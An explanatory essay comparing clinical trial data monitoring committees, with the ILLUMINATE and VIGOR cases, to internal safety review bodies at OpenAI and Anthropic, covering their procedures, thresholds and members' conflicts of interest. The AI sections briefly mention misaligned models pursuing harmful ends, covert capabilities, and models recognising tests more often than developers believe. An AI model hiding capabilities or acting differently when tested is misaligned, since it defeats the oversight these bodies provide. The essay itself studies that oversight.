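# Internal safety review bodies at frontier AI developers compared with clinical trial data monitoring committees

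## How does a data monitoring committee work?

A data monitoring committee (DMC) is a small group of outside experts who review a clinical trial's results while it is still running and advise its sponsor whether to continue, change or stop it. The sponsor is the company or institution that starts the trial, pays for it and is legally responsible for it. Most committees consist of doctors who know the disease and at least one statistician. This group is also often called a data and safety monitoring board.

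Companies that train frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, have set up review bodies with a similar job. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews tests of dangerous capabilities and makes recommendations to management, while a board committee, the Safety and Security Committee, oversees safety decisions. At Anthropic, a staff member called the Responsible Scaling Officer implements the company's safety policy. In both industries, organisations must decide how to respond to bad results even though they benefit from good ones. Medicine has had much longer to work on this problem and has developed an unusual arrangement in which the sponsor agrees not to look at its own results.

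### Why the sponsor stays blind

Most DMCs oversee randomised trials, in which researchers use chance to assign each patient to either the new treatment or a comparison treatment. The two groups, called the trial's arms, should then be alike in everything else. Blinding means hiding the assignments. In a double-blind trial, neither the patients nor their doctors know who is getting which treatment. Results are "unblinded" when they show which treatment each group received.

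A large trial can run for years, and an unsafe drug harms participants long before the planned end. Somebody therefore has to examine the results by treatment group before the trial is over, which is called an interim analysis.

Individual case reports usually cannot show whether a drug caused a medical event. There are a few exceptions, such as agranulocytosis, a collapse in white blood cells, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the agency that approves medicines, mentions as an event that can point to the drug from a single case. But some elderly diabetics will have heart attacks on any treatment, so only a difference in rates between the trial's arms can show that the drug is causing more of them.

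The sponsor is badly placed to make that comparison, since it may have spent years and a great deal of money on the drug. But knowing the interim results can make the final result untrustworthy even when nobody cheats. A doctor who hears that the new drug is ahead may hesitate to enrol a very sick patient who could be assigned to the other arm. A company scientist who knows that the drug is failing on heart attacks and doing well on strokes may find good reasons to make strokes the main outcome. The FDA's *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), the fullest recent official account of the committee's role, emphasizes this point and adds that a sponsor that has not seen its interim results is freer to change its trial. If a rival's trial reports halfway through, the sponsor can change its own design in response without being suspected of acting on its own results.

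In 1967 an outside advisory group to the US National Institutes of Health proposed that large heart trials should have a formal committee to review the accumulating data for safety, effectiveness and the conduct of the trial. Its report, known as the Greenberg Report after the group's chairman, the biostatistician Bernard Greenberg, was not published until 1988, in the journal *Controlled Clinical Trials*. According to the FDA, some trials already had monitoring committees in the early 1960s, but the concept of a formal one came from the 1967 group. The group reasoned that people close to the design and running of a trial could not be fully objective about its interim data and so should not see the data unblinded. The sponsors were mostly public agencies with no product to sell, so the original concern was researchers' attachment to their own study. Commercial motives became an additional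 concern when industry adopted the practice in the 1990s.

### One review from start to finish

A data monitoring committee follows a charter, which sets out its rules in writing. The FDA recommends that the charter cover the committee's purpose, the questions it will consider, the recommendations it may make, the meeting schedule, the quorum, and who may attend each part of a meeting and read each report. Either the sponsor or the committee can draft the charter, and the other then agrees to it. All members should accept it before the first interim analysis, and ideally before the first patient enrols, because anyone who writes or amends the rules after seeing the results may, knowingly or not, fit the rules to the results. For the same reason, the FDA wants the charter to bar the committee from redesigning the trial once it has seen unblinded data.

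Even modest trials routinely have charters of this kind. The protocol of a liver transplant trial, *End-ischemic hypothermic oxygenated perfusion for extended criteria donors in liver transplantation*, provides for a board of at least two clinical experts and a methodologist or statistician. The members sign a charter at the start and first review the data when each group has reached 20 patients.

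When a review is due, data from the participating hospitals go to an independent statistical group, whose members are separate from the sponsor's trial team. The group combines the outcomes with the list of who received which treatment. It serves the committee but is not part of it, and the committee has its own voting statistician. The FDA holds that the trial is best protected when the people who prepare unblinded reports are external to the sponsor and take no part in discussions about changing the design. It also acknowledges a drawback, which is that outsiders have to acquire the close familiarity with the trial that good analysis requires.

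The statisticians then write two reports. The open report pools data from all patients and covers how many have enrolled, dropped out or turned out to be ineligible, and whether the hospitals send their data on time. The sponsor receives this report and can pass it on. The closed report compares deaths, serious side effects and effectiveness between the trial's arms, and it goes only to the committee.

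The meeting is likewise divided into open and closed sessions. In the open session, representatives of the sponsor, the investigators and sometimes the FDA can talk with the committee about enrolment, data quality or news from other trials. After they leave, only the members and the statistician who prepared the analysis remain for the closed session, where they compare results between the trial arms. They consider benefit as well as harm, because a side effect that would be unacceptable in an ineffective drug may be acceptable in one that saves lives. The committee may then call the sponsor back in to hear its recommendation.

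A data monitoring committee (DMC) most often recommends that the trial carry on, and the FDA suggests that its whole report can then be as short as "The DMC recommends that the trial continue as designed." The sponsor learns that the committee has met and found no reason to intervene, but not which arm is doing better. If the committee wants a change, such as a lower dose, a pause in enrolment or an end to the trial, it has to give reasons. The FDA advises releasing only the data that the sponsor needs to make a reasonable decision, and suggests that sponsors limit access to those data until they have decided. The results are then still mostly confidential if the sponsor rejects the recommendation and the trial continues.

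The committee or its statisticians keep the minutes of the closed session, which are separate from those of the open session, and the FDA may ask for them once the trial is complete. The sponsor makes the decision, and *Essential statistical principles of clinical trials of pain treatments* stresses that the committee's role is purely advisory.

Several other groups also oversee a trial. The DMC differs from them mainly in the information its members see, as the following outline of the FDA's recommendations shows.

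| Group | Job | Access to results by arm during the trial |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | Pays for the trial and decides on recommendations | None, apart from what the committee releases with a recommendation |
| Steering committee | Guides the running of the trial; usually includes sponsor staff | None |
| Institutional review board | Judges the ethics of the trial before and during it | Generally none |
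| Endpoint committee | Decides whether a reported event, such as a heart attack, meets the trial's definition | None |
| Site monitors | Check records and procedures at the hospitals | None |
| Safety review team | Decides whether side effects call for a report to the FDA | Safety data only, no effectiveness data |
| Independent statistical group | Prepares the closed report | Full |
| DMC | Recommends that the trial continue, change or stop | Full |

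Not every committee knows which treatment each group received. In an intensive-care feeding trial, under the protocol *The impact of high versus standard enteral protein provision on functional recovery*, the board reviews deaths in the two groups without knowing which diet each received. The FDA would not count such coded results as blinded. Anyone who sees that patients in group A are dying faster than those in group B learns that the treatments differ in effect, and can often guess which group received which.

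### The rules, and which trials they reach

US regulations require a data monitoring committee only for emergency research in which patients cannot give consent. Everything else about these committees is covered by guidance, which the FDA does not treat as legally binding on sponsors.

The guidance in force in the United States dates from March 2006. The 2024 text is a proposed replacement, which the FDA issued for comment that February and, as of late July 2026, still listed as a draft that was not in effect. The draft still shows how the agency's thinking has changed, because it takes account of committees in smaller trials, longer charters, and single committees that oversee a drug's whole development programme. In Europe, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) has had a guideline since the mid-2000s, which also treats the committee as an adviser to the sponsor. The International Council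 for Harmonisation (ICH), through which regulators and industry agree on common standards, covers the subject in its guideline on good clinical practice. Under the current revision, E6(R3), which ICH adopted in January 2025, the sponsor *may* establish a committee. An older ICH guideline on trial statistics, E9 of 1998, covers interim analyses and the committees that review them.

The sponsor decides whether to have a committee, but the FDA strongly recommends one when patients are at risk of death or serious harm, such as a stroke or heart attack. It sees additional reason for one when the patients are vulnerable, such as newborns, or when doctors have little experience with the type of treatment. Trials in rare diseases and early trials of risky cancer drugs now often have committees too.

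Many other trials have no data monitoring committee. All trials need some plan for monitoring safety, but the sponsor's own safety staff can often carry it out, particularly when the likely side effects are recognisable from individual cases. The FDA also considers a committee of little value in trials that enrol patients quickly and follow them only briefly, because these may end before a committee can meet. If a short trial is dangerous enough to need a committee anyway, the FDA recommends building in pauses, for example before each dose increase, to give the committee time to review the data.

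### ILLUMINATE

Pfizer's trial of torcetrapib, called ILLUMINATE, shows how the procedure works under pressure. Torcetrapib raised HDL, or "good" cholesterol, by blocking a protein that moves cholesterol between particles in the blood, and Pfizer hoped it would prevent heart attacks. *Effects of Torcetrapib in Patients at High Risk for Coronary Events* (Barter, Caulfield and colleagues, 2007) reports on the double-blind trial, which involved 15,067 patients at high risk of heart disease. Of these, 7,533 took torcetrapib with atorvastatin, Pfizer's established cholesterol drug, and 7,534 took atorvastatin with a placebo. Enrolment ran from August 2004 to December 2005, and patients were to be followed for an average of four and a half years.

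To everyone outside the monitoring board, torcetrapib appeared to be working. After a year on the drug, patients' HDL cholesterol had risen by 72 percent and their LDL, the harmful kind, had fallen by 25 percent. Their blood pressure had also risen somewhat, an effect Pfizer knew about from other trials and had played down in October 2006. According to the Pink Sheet's *Pfizer Terminates Torcetrapib Program* (2006), overall mortality in the trial was lower than expected, so someone who saw only the pooled total might well have felt reassured. The problem was an imbalance in deaths between the arms, which the pooled total did not show.

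The board checked deaths every month and a wider set of outcomes every quarter. In late October, after a quarterly review, it told Pfizer that the trial could continue. At its monthly review on Friday 1 December, it counted 82 deaths in the torcetrapib arm and 51 in the other arm. The difference crossed the limit that the trial's planners had set in advance.

Pfizer stopped the torcetrapib trial and announced the decision about a day after the monitors recommended a halt, according to *End of Drug Trial Is a Big Loss for Pfizer* in the *New York Times* (Berenson, 2006). The monitors telephoned their recommendation on Friday evening. Pfizer's chief scientist, John LaMattina, heard the news at seven on Saturday morning, the company's leaders were on a conference call by eight, and less than three hours later they decided to stop. Pfizer began notifying the hospitals that afternoon, told the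 FDA at four o'clock, and made the decision public shortly after nine in the evening. It ended every other torcetrapib trial at the same time.

The accounts differ on when the recommendation arrived. Patient Care, a medical news outlet, also says the board reported late on Friday. According to the FDA's account in Diagnostic and Interventional Cardiology's *Pfizer Halts CV Drug Trial* (2006), the board notified Pfizer early on Saturday morning. An intermediary may partly explain the difference. Medical Xpress' *Major paper informs debate on use of good cholesterol raising drugs* (2007), which carried a statement from a research institute involved in the trial, says the steering committee passed the board's finding to the company. By either account, Pfizer decided in less than a day, and perhaps in only a few hours.

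The claim that Pfizer was blind until then comes from the company and from investigators whose trial it funded. Pfizer (2006) released a statement in which Philip Barter, the chairman of the steering committee, said that only the board had access to the unblinded safety data and that the news was totally unexpected. The company's behaviour fits that claim. On Thursday 30 November, a day before the board's call, chief executive Jeffrey Kindler told investors that torcetrapib could be among the most important heart drugs in decades. He probably would not have risked saying so if he had known the death counts.

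The case was also easy because the board had a large difference in deaths, a limit agreed beforehand and a sponsor that accepted its advice the next morning. ILLUMINATE is therefore not evidence of how a committee fares against a company that wants to continue. Pfizer did have plenty of reason to continue. It had invested nearly $1 billion in the drug, and its market value fell by $21 billion after the announcement, according to The New York Sun's *Pfizer Shares Fall 11% on Failure Of Cholesterol Drug*.

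The final analysis supported the board's judgment. Barter and colleagues put the risk of death on torcetrapib at 1.58 times the risk without it, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.14 to 2.19. The complete death counts were somewhat higher than those of 1 December. The American College of Cardiology's *Investigation of Lipid Level Management to Understand its Impact in Atherosclerotic Events* (2010) lists 49 deaths from cardiovascular causes in the torcetrapib arm against 35 in the comparison arm, and 40 from other causes against 20. The investigators could not establish why the drug killed people. When the trial stopped, half the patients had been in it for less than 550 days, about a third of the planned period. If the gap of 31 deaths that the board saw had kept widening at the same pace until the planned end, roughly sixty more people would have died.

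## Who reviews safety results inside AI developers?

The monitors of the ILLUMINATE trial could compare death counts with a limit agreed in advance. Reviewers at AI developers have less straightforward evidence. They have to judge what a criminal could do with a model, or whether the model acted against its users' wishes, and many of the harms that worry them have never happened.

Internal safety review bodies rely heavily on dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could help cause severe harm, for example with biological weapons or cyberattacks. The biological tests in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) cover five stages of making a weapon, from the first idea to its release, including whether the model can give useful advice when a laboratory procedure goes wrong. Testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses requests, because refusals would hide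 what the model can do, and they connect it to the best supporting software available. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound on the model's capabilities, since someone may later find a better way to get dangerous work out of it.

A safety framework is a developer's published policy linking evaluation results to safeguards and decisions. It lists the capabilities the company watches for, the thresholds at which it should act, and the people who review the evidence. In a drug trial, the protocol would cover some of these matters and the monitoring committee's charter would cover the rest.

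### A new model at OpenAI

OpenAI issued version 2 of its Preparedness Framework on 15 April 2025. The company uses it to track three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (the ability to speed up AI research). OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

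Each kind of capability has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it significantly increases an existing danger, and Critical if it creates an unprecedented kind of danger. In cybersecurity, for instance, a High model could carry out an entire attack on a reasonably well-defended target, while a Critical model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards in place before it deploys a model at either level, and for a Critical model it must also have them during development.

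OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG), made up of leaders from different parts of the company, oversees the framework. It might review, for example, a new model that seems unusually good at finding security flaws.

OpenAI's framework covers every frontier model the company plans to release, as well as employee-only systems that can act on their own and substantially advance the state of the art. An older model is reviewed again if OpenAI changes how it offers the model so much that the earlier reports no longer fit, for example by letting customers retrain it. When it is unclear whether the framework applies, the SAG decides.

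The model then goes through a set of automated tests. OpenAI has set an indicative threshold for each test beforehand, which is a score that suggests a model may have reached the High or Critical level. Staff put the scores and anything that might affect their interpretation into a Capabilities Report and submit it to the SAG.

An indicative threshold is less binding than a comparison with a clinical trial's limit on deaths might suggest. The SAG considers all the available evidence, including how sound the tests were, and can conclude that the model has crossed a capability threshold, that it has not, or that the group needs more information. In the last case it asks for what OpenAI calls a deep dive, which could include attacks by expert testers, laboratory studies or an evaluation by an outside organisation. The SAG may also seek independent expert opinion on the evidence.

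OpenAI's handling of its model Astra in the summer of 2026 shows how such a determination can develop. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out a Critical level of cyber capability in the model. The company had reached this view the night before, after several days of internal evaluations and on the advice of experts. After more tests, it concluded in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that the model did meet the threshold. OpenAI thus made its uncertainty public more than three weeks before the evidence was firm.

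If the imaginary model has reached the High level, its developers have to show that they can contain the risk. They identify how severe harm could occur and choose safeguards against each possibility. For each safeguard, they decide how to measure whether it works and what result would be good enough. OpenAI treats malicious users and misaligned models, which pursue harmful ends by themselves, as separate problems. For malicious users, the developers might argue that their monitoring would catch hackers before they did much damage. They could support this with figures on how often hired attackers escaped detection and how quickly the company closed known loopholes.

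This material goes into a Safeguards Report, which also states how much risk would remain and what is still unknown. The SAG reads it alongside the Capabilities Report. It also considers other companies' models that have crossed the same threshold, because a release adds less danger if a similar model is already available. The group can then recommend deployment, ask for further tests of the safeguards, or find them insufficient and propose stronger ones or a more limited release. OpenAI wants the group's recommendations to be as targeted and undisruptive as possible while still reducing the risk. The chair makes any final decision the group needs, so even a divided SAG can produce a recommendation.

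The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) sends its recommendation, with reasons, to the CEO or someone the CEO designates, whom the framework calls OpenAI Leadership. That person decides whether to release the model and accepts any remaining risk. If a danger develops suddenly, the company can ask the SAG for an urgent review, and company leaders can also decide without the group.

The board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) has no fixed place in this sequence, so a release can go through the whole procedure without the committee's approval. The SSC can see how the process works, review decisions, and require reports and information from management. The board can reverse a decision where necessary.

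The SAG has the advisory role of a data monitoring committee, but it also approves OpenAI's threat models, which describe how a capability could lead to severe harm. It reviews proposed changes to the framework and advises management on investments that future models will require. Unlike a monitoring committee, which oversees a single trial under a fixed charter, the SAG helps write the rules it applies to successive models, and it answers to the executives who appoint its members.

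### OpenAI's rules in late 2026

*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. The company does not appear to have published the new version by late November, and its Astra announcement of 1 September still linked to the framework of April 2025. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, OpenAI rated another model, GPT-6 Cyber, as Critical on 5 November, up from its predecessor's High. OpenAI was therefore still using the two levels, and version 2 remains the fullest public account of what the SAG does.

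That version does not specify safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard, and OpenAI was to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified them. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it had no Critical models and expected to update the framework before it had one. Astra crossed the threshold before a revised framework was public. OpenAI described safeguards for Critical capabilities in the Astra announcement, so the SAG may well have had a standard to apply. But that standard was not in the framework, where outsiders are supposed to learn how the company makes these decisions.

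On 28 May, OpenAI published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). The *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets its legal duties, chiefly under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It applies to much smaller disasters than the Preparedness Framework does, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage from a single incident. It also covers harmful manipulation and loss of control over a model, neither of which is a tracked category in the older document. It has three tiers instead of High and Critical, though in cybersecurity the upper two repeat the older definitions almost word for word.

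Under the newer framework, when OpenAI accepts a model's remaining risk, it writes down why the risk is acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that justification might fail. Anyone who later reviews the decision can check whether any of those conditions has occurred. Recommendations from the SAG and outside experts inform this written justification "as available and appropriate," which could allow OpenAI to justify accepting a risk without a recommendation from the SAG.

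OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) leaves a similar uncertainty. It divides a model's life into research, use by OpenAI's own employees, and external release, and requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. The company has also begun to use safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough for its setting. OpenAI's determinations "may be reviewed" with the SAG and overseen by the SSC, which the company now describes as a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

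Under version 2, every covered model's Capabilities Report goes to the SAG. The November wording could mean that OpenAI now settles some of these cases without the group, or it could reflect the larger number of reviews, many of them at early stages that did not go to the SAG under version 2. The second reading seems more likely to me, but OpenAI's wording is consistent with both.

OpenAI has at least one other advisory group with a similar name. In December 2025 it announced plans for a Frontier Risk Council, which was to bring in experienced cyber defenders to work closely with the company's teams (Coulton, 2025, in *OpenAI*). The council was to advise on security, and it has no role in version 2's review procedure.

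### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic's main review looks at the company's models together, whereas OpenAI's review is triggered by a planned deployment. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, centres on a Risk Report that the company publishes every three to six months. The report covers all released models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds than earlier models did. Many of the models are therefore already in use when they are reviewed.

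Anthropic's own subject experts assess the risks and write the first draft. They describe how a catastrophe could happen, what the tests showed about each model, and which protections are in place. They then estimate the remaining danger and explain whether the benefits of going ahead justify it.

Anthropic next asks colleagues to check the draft report for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and places where more evidence is needed, and it usually seeks comments from trusted outsiders as well. The authors may revise the report in response, and the people who approve it also receive the criticism. Version 2 of OpenAI's framework has no equivalent round of written criticism by colleagues, although the SAG can commission outside opinions.

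The CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and settle any development or deployment plans that depend on it. After approving the report, they promptly send it to the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), along with their decisions and the internal criticism. Both bodies therefore ordinarily learn of a decision after the executives have made it.

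The order changes if Anthropic relies heavily on a marginal risk analysis in deciding to go ahead, meaning the argument that its models add little to a danger that other developers' models create anyway. The board and the LTBT must then both approve the Risk Report. OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable protections. It must acknowledge the change publicly and remain more protective than the other developer, but it does not need special approval from its board. Anthropic's rule is stricter on this point, and it applies to an argument that a company under competitive pressure will find especially attractive.

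A new model will often be ready between two Risk Reports. If Anthropic releases one that is significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed publicly, it publishes a separate analysis of that model. If an internal model poses significantly greater risks, Anthropic has 30 days after recognising them to publish the analysis. The RSO's duties include approving relevant development and deployment decisions, but the policy does not require the full sequence of drafting, criticism and approval for these separate analyses. The next Risk Report must discuss whether any internal deployments that would otherwise have gone unreviewed still appear reasonable.

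Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, shows what the CEO and the RSO have to approve. Its section on misalignment argues from numbered claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. The section also lists ways this argument could be wrong, such as models recognising tests more often than the company believes. The report describes the review that takes place before Anthropic deploys a model internally. It also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment, though Claude is Anthropic's own model and so hardly an independent critic.

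A reviewer of such a document has to find the weakest claim in a long chain of reasoning, and the thresholds do not always make this easier. For example, Anthropic considers its threshold for automated AI research met if models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation has dramatically accelerated AI progress. The second condition requires progress to double in speed. In the policy's example, developers normally triple their computing power in a year and also make their algorithms three times as efficient, for a combined improvement of 3 × 3 = 9. Two years of such progress would give 9 × 9 = 81, so an 81-fold improvement within one year would count as double speed.

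The arithmetic is clear, but someone still has to estimate how fast progress would have been without AI and how much of the increase is due to automation. Anthropic revised this threshold in April and again in July 2026, and concedes that it has been hard to put into practice. In February, Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the research threshold then in force, but added that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgments than the company would like.

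Almost any board would have noticed the gap in deaths in the torcetrapib trial. With a threshold of this kind, however, the outcome depends more on who the reviewers are and what position they hold than it does in many drug trials.

### The Responsible Scaling Officer and the trust

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is one person, not a committee, and has the power to approve decisions. The Responsible Scaling Policy does not name the officer, so Anthropic can appoint someone else without changing the policy.

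The job has six listed duties. The officer:

- proposes updates to the policy when needed;
- approves relevant decisions about developing or deploying models, on the basis of the risk assessments;
- checks major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, for consistency with the policy;
- oversees the policy's implementation and makes sure that it has enough resources;
- receives and deals with reports that the company may have broken its rules;
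- decides how to interpret and apply the policy when its meaning is unclear.

The RSO's job is much larger than that of anyone on a data monitoring committee, because the RSO helps to write the rules, interprets them, runs the programme and approves its results. This has practical advantages. Unlike a part-time committee of outsiders, the RSO knows the models well, can act between scheduled reviews, and has the authority to obtain staff and money for safety work. But an RSO who approves a Risk Report is also judging a programme that he or she runs.

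Anthropic has some checks on its Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO). Employees can report a possible breach of the policy, anonymously if they wish, to at least one executive who does not answer to the RSO. If the complaint concerns the RSO's conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member. The board receives quarterly updates on these reports and approves policy changes proposed by the CEO and the RSO. About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside review of whether it followed the policy's main procedures, but the review does not focus on whether Anthropic's conclusions about risk were right.

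The LTBT is an outside trust that elects directors of Anthropic. The company briefs it regularly on model training, test results, safeguards and risk analyses, and the board consults it on changes to the policy. Since version 3.2 of the policy, dated 29 April 2026, the trust has been able to request an external review of a Risk Report, and it must approve the choice of reviewers. Except in the marginal-risk cases, the trust has no vote on whether a model goes ahead.

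### Other developers

Developers have borrowed parts of their frameworks from one another. OpenAI notes that its paired reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel those in an earlier version of Anthropic's policy, and that Meta's Frontier AI Framework informed OpenAI's criteria for choosing which capabilities to track.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses critical capability levels, which correspond to the thresholds at OpenAI and Anthropic. Google DeepMind (2025) explained in September 2025 that its assessments identify risks systematically, analyse a model's capabilities and end by explicitly determining whether the risk is acceptable. This is much the same judgment as a SAG recommendation or the approval of a Risk Report. In version 3.1, of 17 April 2026, the company added a category called tracked capability levels in certain domains.

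The following comparison of the arrangements at OpenAI and Anthropic is based on version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's November 2026 description of the SSC, and version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy.

| Body | Members | What it works from | What it produces | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAG (OpenAI) | Company leaders from different functions | Capabilities Reports, Safeguards Reports and any expert opinion it requests | Findings on capability levels; recommendations on safeguards and deployment | The CEO or a person the CEO designates |
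| SSC (OpenAI) | Directors on the OpenAI Foundation's board | Reports and information from management | Oversight and review of decisions | The board can reverse management's decision |
| RSO (Anthropic) | One member of staff | Draft Risk Report with internal and any outside criticism | Approval of the report and of related plans | The CEO and the RSO |
| Board (Anthropic) | Company directors | Approved Risk Report, the decisions and internal criticism | Approval of policy changes, and of reports that depend heavily on marginal risk | The board on policy changes; the board and the LTBT on those reports |
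| LTBT (Anthropic) | Trustees of an outside trust | The same material as the board, plus regular briefings | Requests for external review; approval of reviewers and of reports that depend heavily on marginal risk | The CEO and the RSO in ordinary cases |

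## Who appoints the reviewers, and what do they stand to gain?

The sponsor of a drug trial usually chooses the members of its data monitoring committee (DMC), sometimes together with the trial's steering committee, and pays them. The FDA accepts this arrangement, and its safeguards cover who may serve and what ties members may have to the sponsor.

### Who may sit on a DMC

Under the FDA's 2024 draft guidance, committee members should have no financial interest that the trial's outcome could substantially affect. Apart from their fee for serving, they should also have no ongoing financial relationship with the company sponsoring the trial or any company testing a competing product. A doctor who earns consulting fees from the sponsor for work on an unrelated drug should therefore stay off the committee, even if the doctor has no financial stake in the trial's outcome. Ties to competitors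 matter because those companies' shareholders may benefit if the trial fails.

The FDA guidance in force, *Establishment and Operation of Clinical Trial Data Monitoring Committees* (2006), is slightly looser than the 2024 draft. It recommends only that members "generally" have no ongoing financial relationship with the sponsor. The draft drops "generally," according to *How to use a data monitoring committee in clinical trials*, a commentary by the law firm Hogan Lovells.

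Members should also have no part in designing or running the trial. The FDA's *Guidance for Clinical Trial Sponsors* (2001), an early draft of the guidance, applies this to doctors who enrol patients in the trial, since knowing the interim results could affect how they recruit and monitor patients. Ideally, members should also have no relationship with the trial's leaders that could affect their objectivity. The 2024 draft adds that the charter should address cases where a member also serves on a committee overseeing the same drug, a related one or a rival.

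The FDA also recognises what it calls an intellectual conflict of interest. Someone with well-known, strong views about whether a treatment works is usually unsuitable for a monitoring committee, because they may read ambiguous results to fit those views even if they have no financial stake.

The sponsor has to check candidates for all of these conflicts. Under the 2001 draft, a serious conflict keeps a person off the committee, while the sponsor discloses minor ones to all the other members. This gives the sponsor some discretion over which conflicts count as minor. The 2024 draft recommends that the charter include procedures for telling the FDA when a member joins or leaves, and why, so a sponsor that follows this advice cannot quietly remove an inconvenient member.

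None of this answers the objection that the sponsor still picks and pays its own monitors. An expert who wants to serve on more committees has a reason to be agreeable, because companies can remember who was difficult. The fee may also give members a reason to let a trial continue, since stopping early means fewer paid meetings. But meeting fees are small compared with the value of a successful drug, and a member with another career can afford to lose them. The FDA's rules aim to ensure that members stand to lose nothing beyond these fees.

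### The VIGOR board

Merck's VIGOR trial shows how a financial tie can damage confidence in a monitoring board, whether or not it affects the board's judgment. The trial began in January 1999 and compared the painkiller Vioxx (rofecoxib) with an older drug, naproxen, in more than 8,000 patients with rheumatoid arthritis. Merck hoped to show that Vioxx caused fewer stomach and bowel problems. The trial had no standard procedure for collecting information on heart problems, and its safety board had no cardiologist.

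Merck appointed Michael Weinblatt, a rheumatologist at Brigham and Women's Hospital, to head the board. In 2006, NPR reported that he and his wife owned $73,000 of Merck stock when he became chairman.

According to NPR's *Timeline* (2007), the board learned that, as of 1 December 1999, patients on Vioxx faced twice the risk of serious heart problems and death as patients on naproxen. It voted to continue the trial but decided that Merck needed a plan for analysing the heart results before the trial ended. Weinblatt and a Merck statistician, Deborah Shapiro, drafted a letter and sent it to Alise Reicin at the company, so one of the sponsor's employees helped write the board's request to the sponsor.

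In January 2000 Merck resisted, wanting to wait and combine the heart results with those of other Vioxx studies. Combining studies can make an estimate more precise, but it can also hide a danger that is clear in one of them, for example because its patients took a higher dose.

The board later defended its vote by saying it could not tell which drug explained the difference. Vioxx might have been harming the heart, or naproxen might have been protecting it, as low-dose aspirin does. The trial had no placebo group to settle the question. Curt Furberg, an expert on clinical trials, pointed out that there was no good evidence that naproxen had a protective effect. Under either explanation, a patient choosing between the two drugs faced a higher risk on Vioxx. The board's uncertainty was real, but it gave more reason to doubt that Vioxx was toxic than to think the trial's patients were safe.

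Merck withdrew Vioxx in September 2004, after a placebo-controlled trial found more heart attacks and strokes among patients taking it. The company's share price fell about 27 percent in a day. An owner of $73,000 in Merck stock would have lost about $20,000.

In a written response to the reports about his shares, Weinblatt said that he had always used his independent medical judgment, free of other interests, and that he believed he had complied with the applicable rules. The known facts do not show that the stock affected the board's decision. He was one of several voting members, and a chairman with no shares might well have voted the same way. The practical reason to exclude people with such conflicts beforehand is that, after a debatable decision, nobody can establish what a conflicted reviewer would have decided without the conflict.

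The case also shows why the FDA needs more than one financial test. Weinblatt could have argued that a trial of one drug would not "substantially" affect a holding in a company as large as Merck. He would have had more trouble with the 2024 draft's broader bar on ongoing financial relationships with the sponsor.

### OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group

The VIGOR board had to interpret an ambiguous comparison, and reviewers of AI models often face ambiguous evidence too. The AI reviewers' interests therefore matter at least as much as those of a trial's monitors.

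Under version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025), the CEO or someone the CEO designates appoints the members and chair of the Safety Advisory Group (SAG). Members serve one-year terms and can be reappointed. OpenAI wants some continuity of experience along with fresh perspectives, and it expects the chair to rotate.

The person who appoints the SAG also receives its recommendations and decides whether to follow them. A pharmaceutical company has similar power when it selects a DMC, but a trial's monitors normally have their main jobs elsewhere. SAG members are company leaders, whose careers depend on the same management. If a member repeatedly recommends delaying releases, management can decline to reappoint them at the end of the year. Version 2 does not require OpenAI to give a reason or tell anyone outside the company.

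Annual terms have an advantage, because a permanent member could become too attached to earlier decisions, while a new one may notice weaknesses that colleagues have stopped seeing. But a single, longer term that management could not cut short would better protect independence. The 2001 FDA draft recommends something similar for trials, where the chair should make a firm commitment to serve until the end.

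Version 2 has no conflict-of-interest rule for SAG members. It does not require them to disclose their shares or to withdraw from a case in which they have a personal interest. It also does not stop the leader of a team that built a model from helping to judge whether the model is safe to release, whereas the FDA would exclude a doctor who enrolled patients in a trial from that trial's committee. OpenAI may well have internal rules on such matters, but outsiders have not seen them and so cannot rely on them.

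The sums at AI developers can be far larger than Weinblatt's holding. OpenAI pays its staff partly in equity, and in October 2025 current and former employees sold about $6.6 billion of their shares at a price that valued the company at $500 billion. The holdings of individual SAG members are not public, but suppose a member has $4 million in shares and expects a delayed release to lower the share price by 5 percent. Recommending the delay would cost that person $200,000 on paper, more than twice the value of the Weinblatts' reported stock.

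Shares in a private company give management additional influence, because their owners can usually sell only when the company permits it. Until May 2024, OpenAI also threatened departing employees, in its exit documents, with the loss of equity they had already earned if they refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. After this became public, OpenAI said it would not take back vested equity and released former employees from these agreements.

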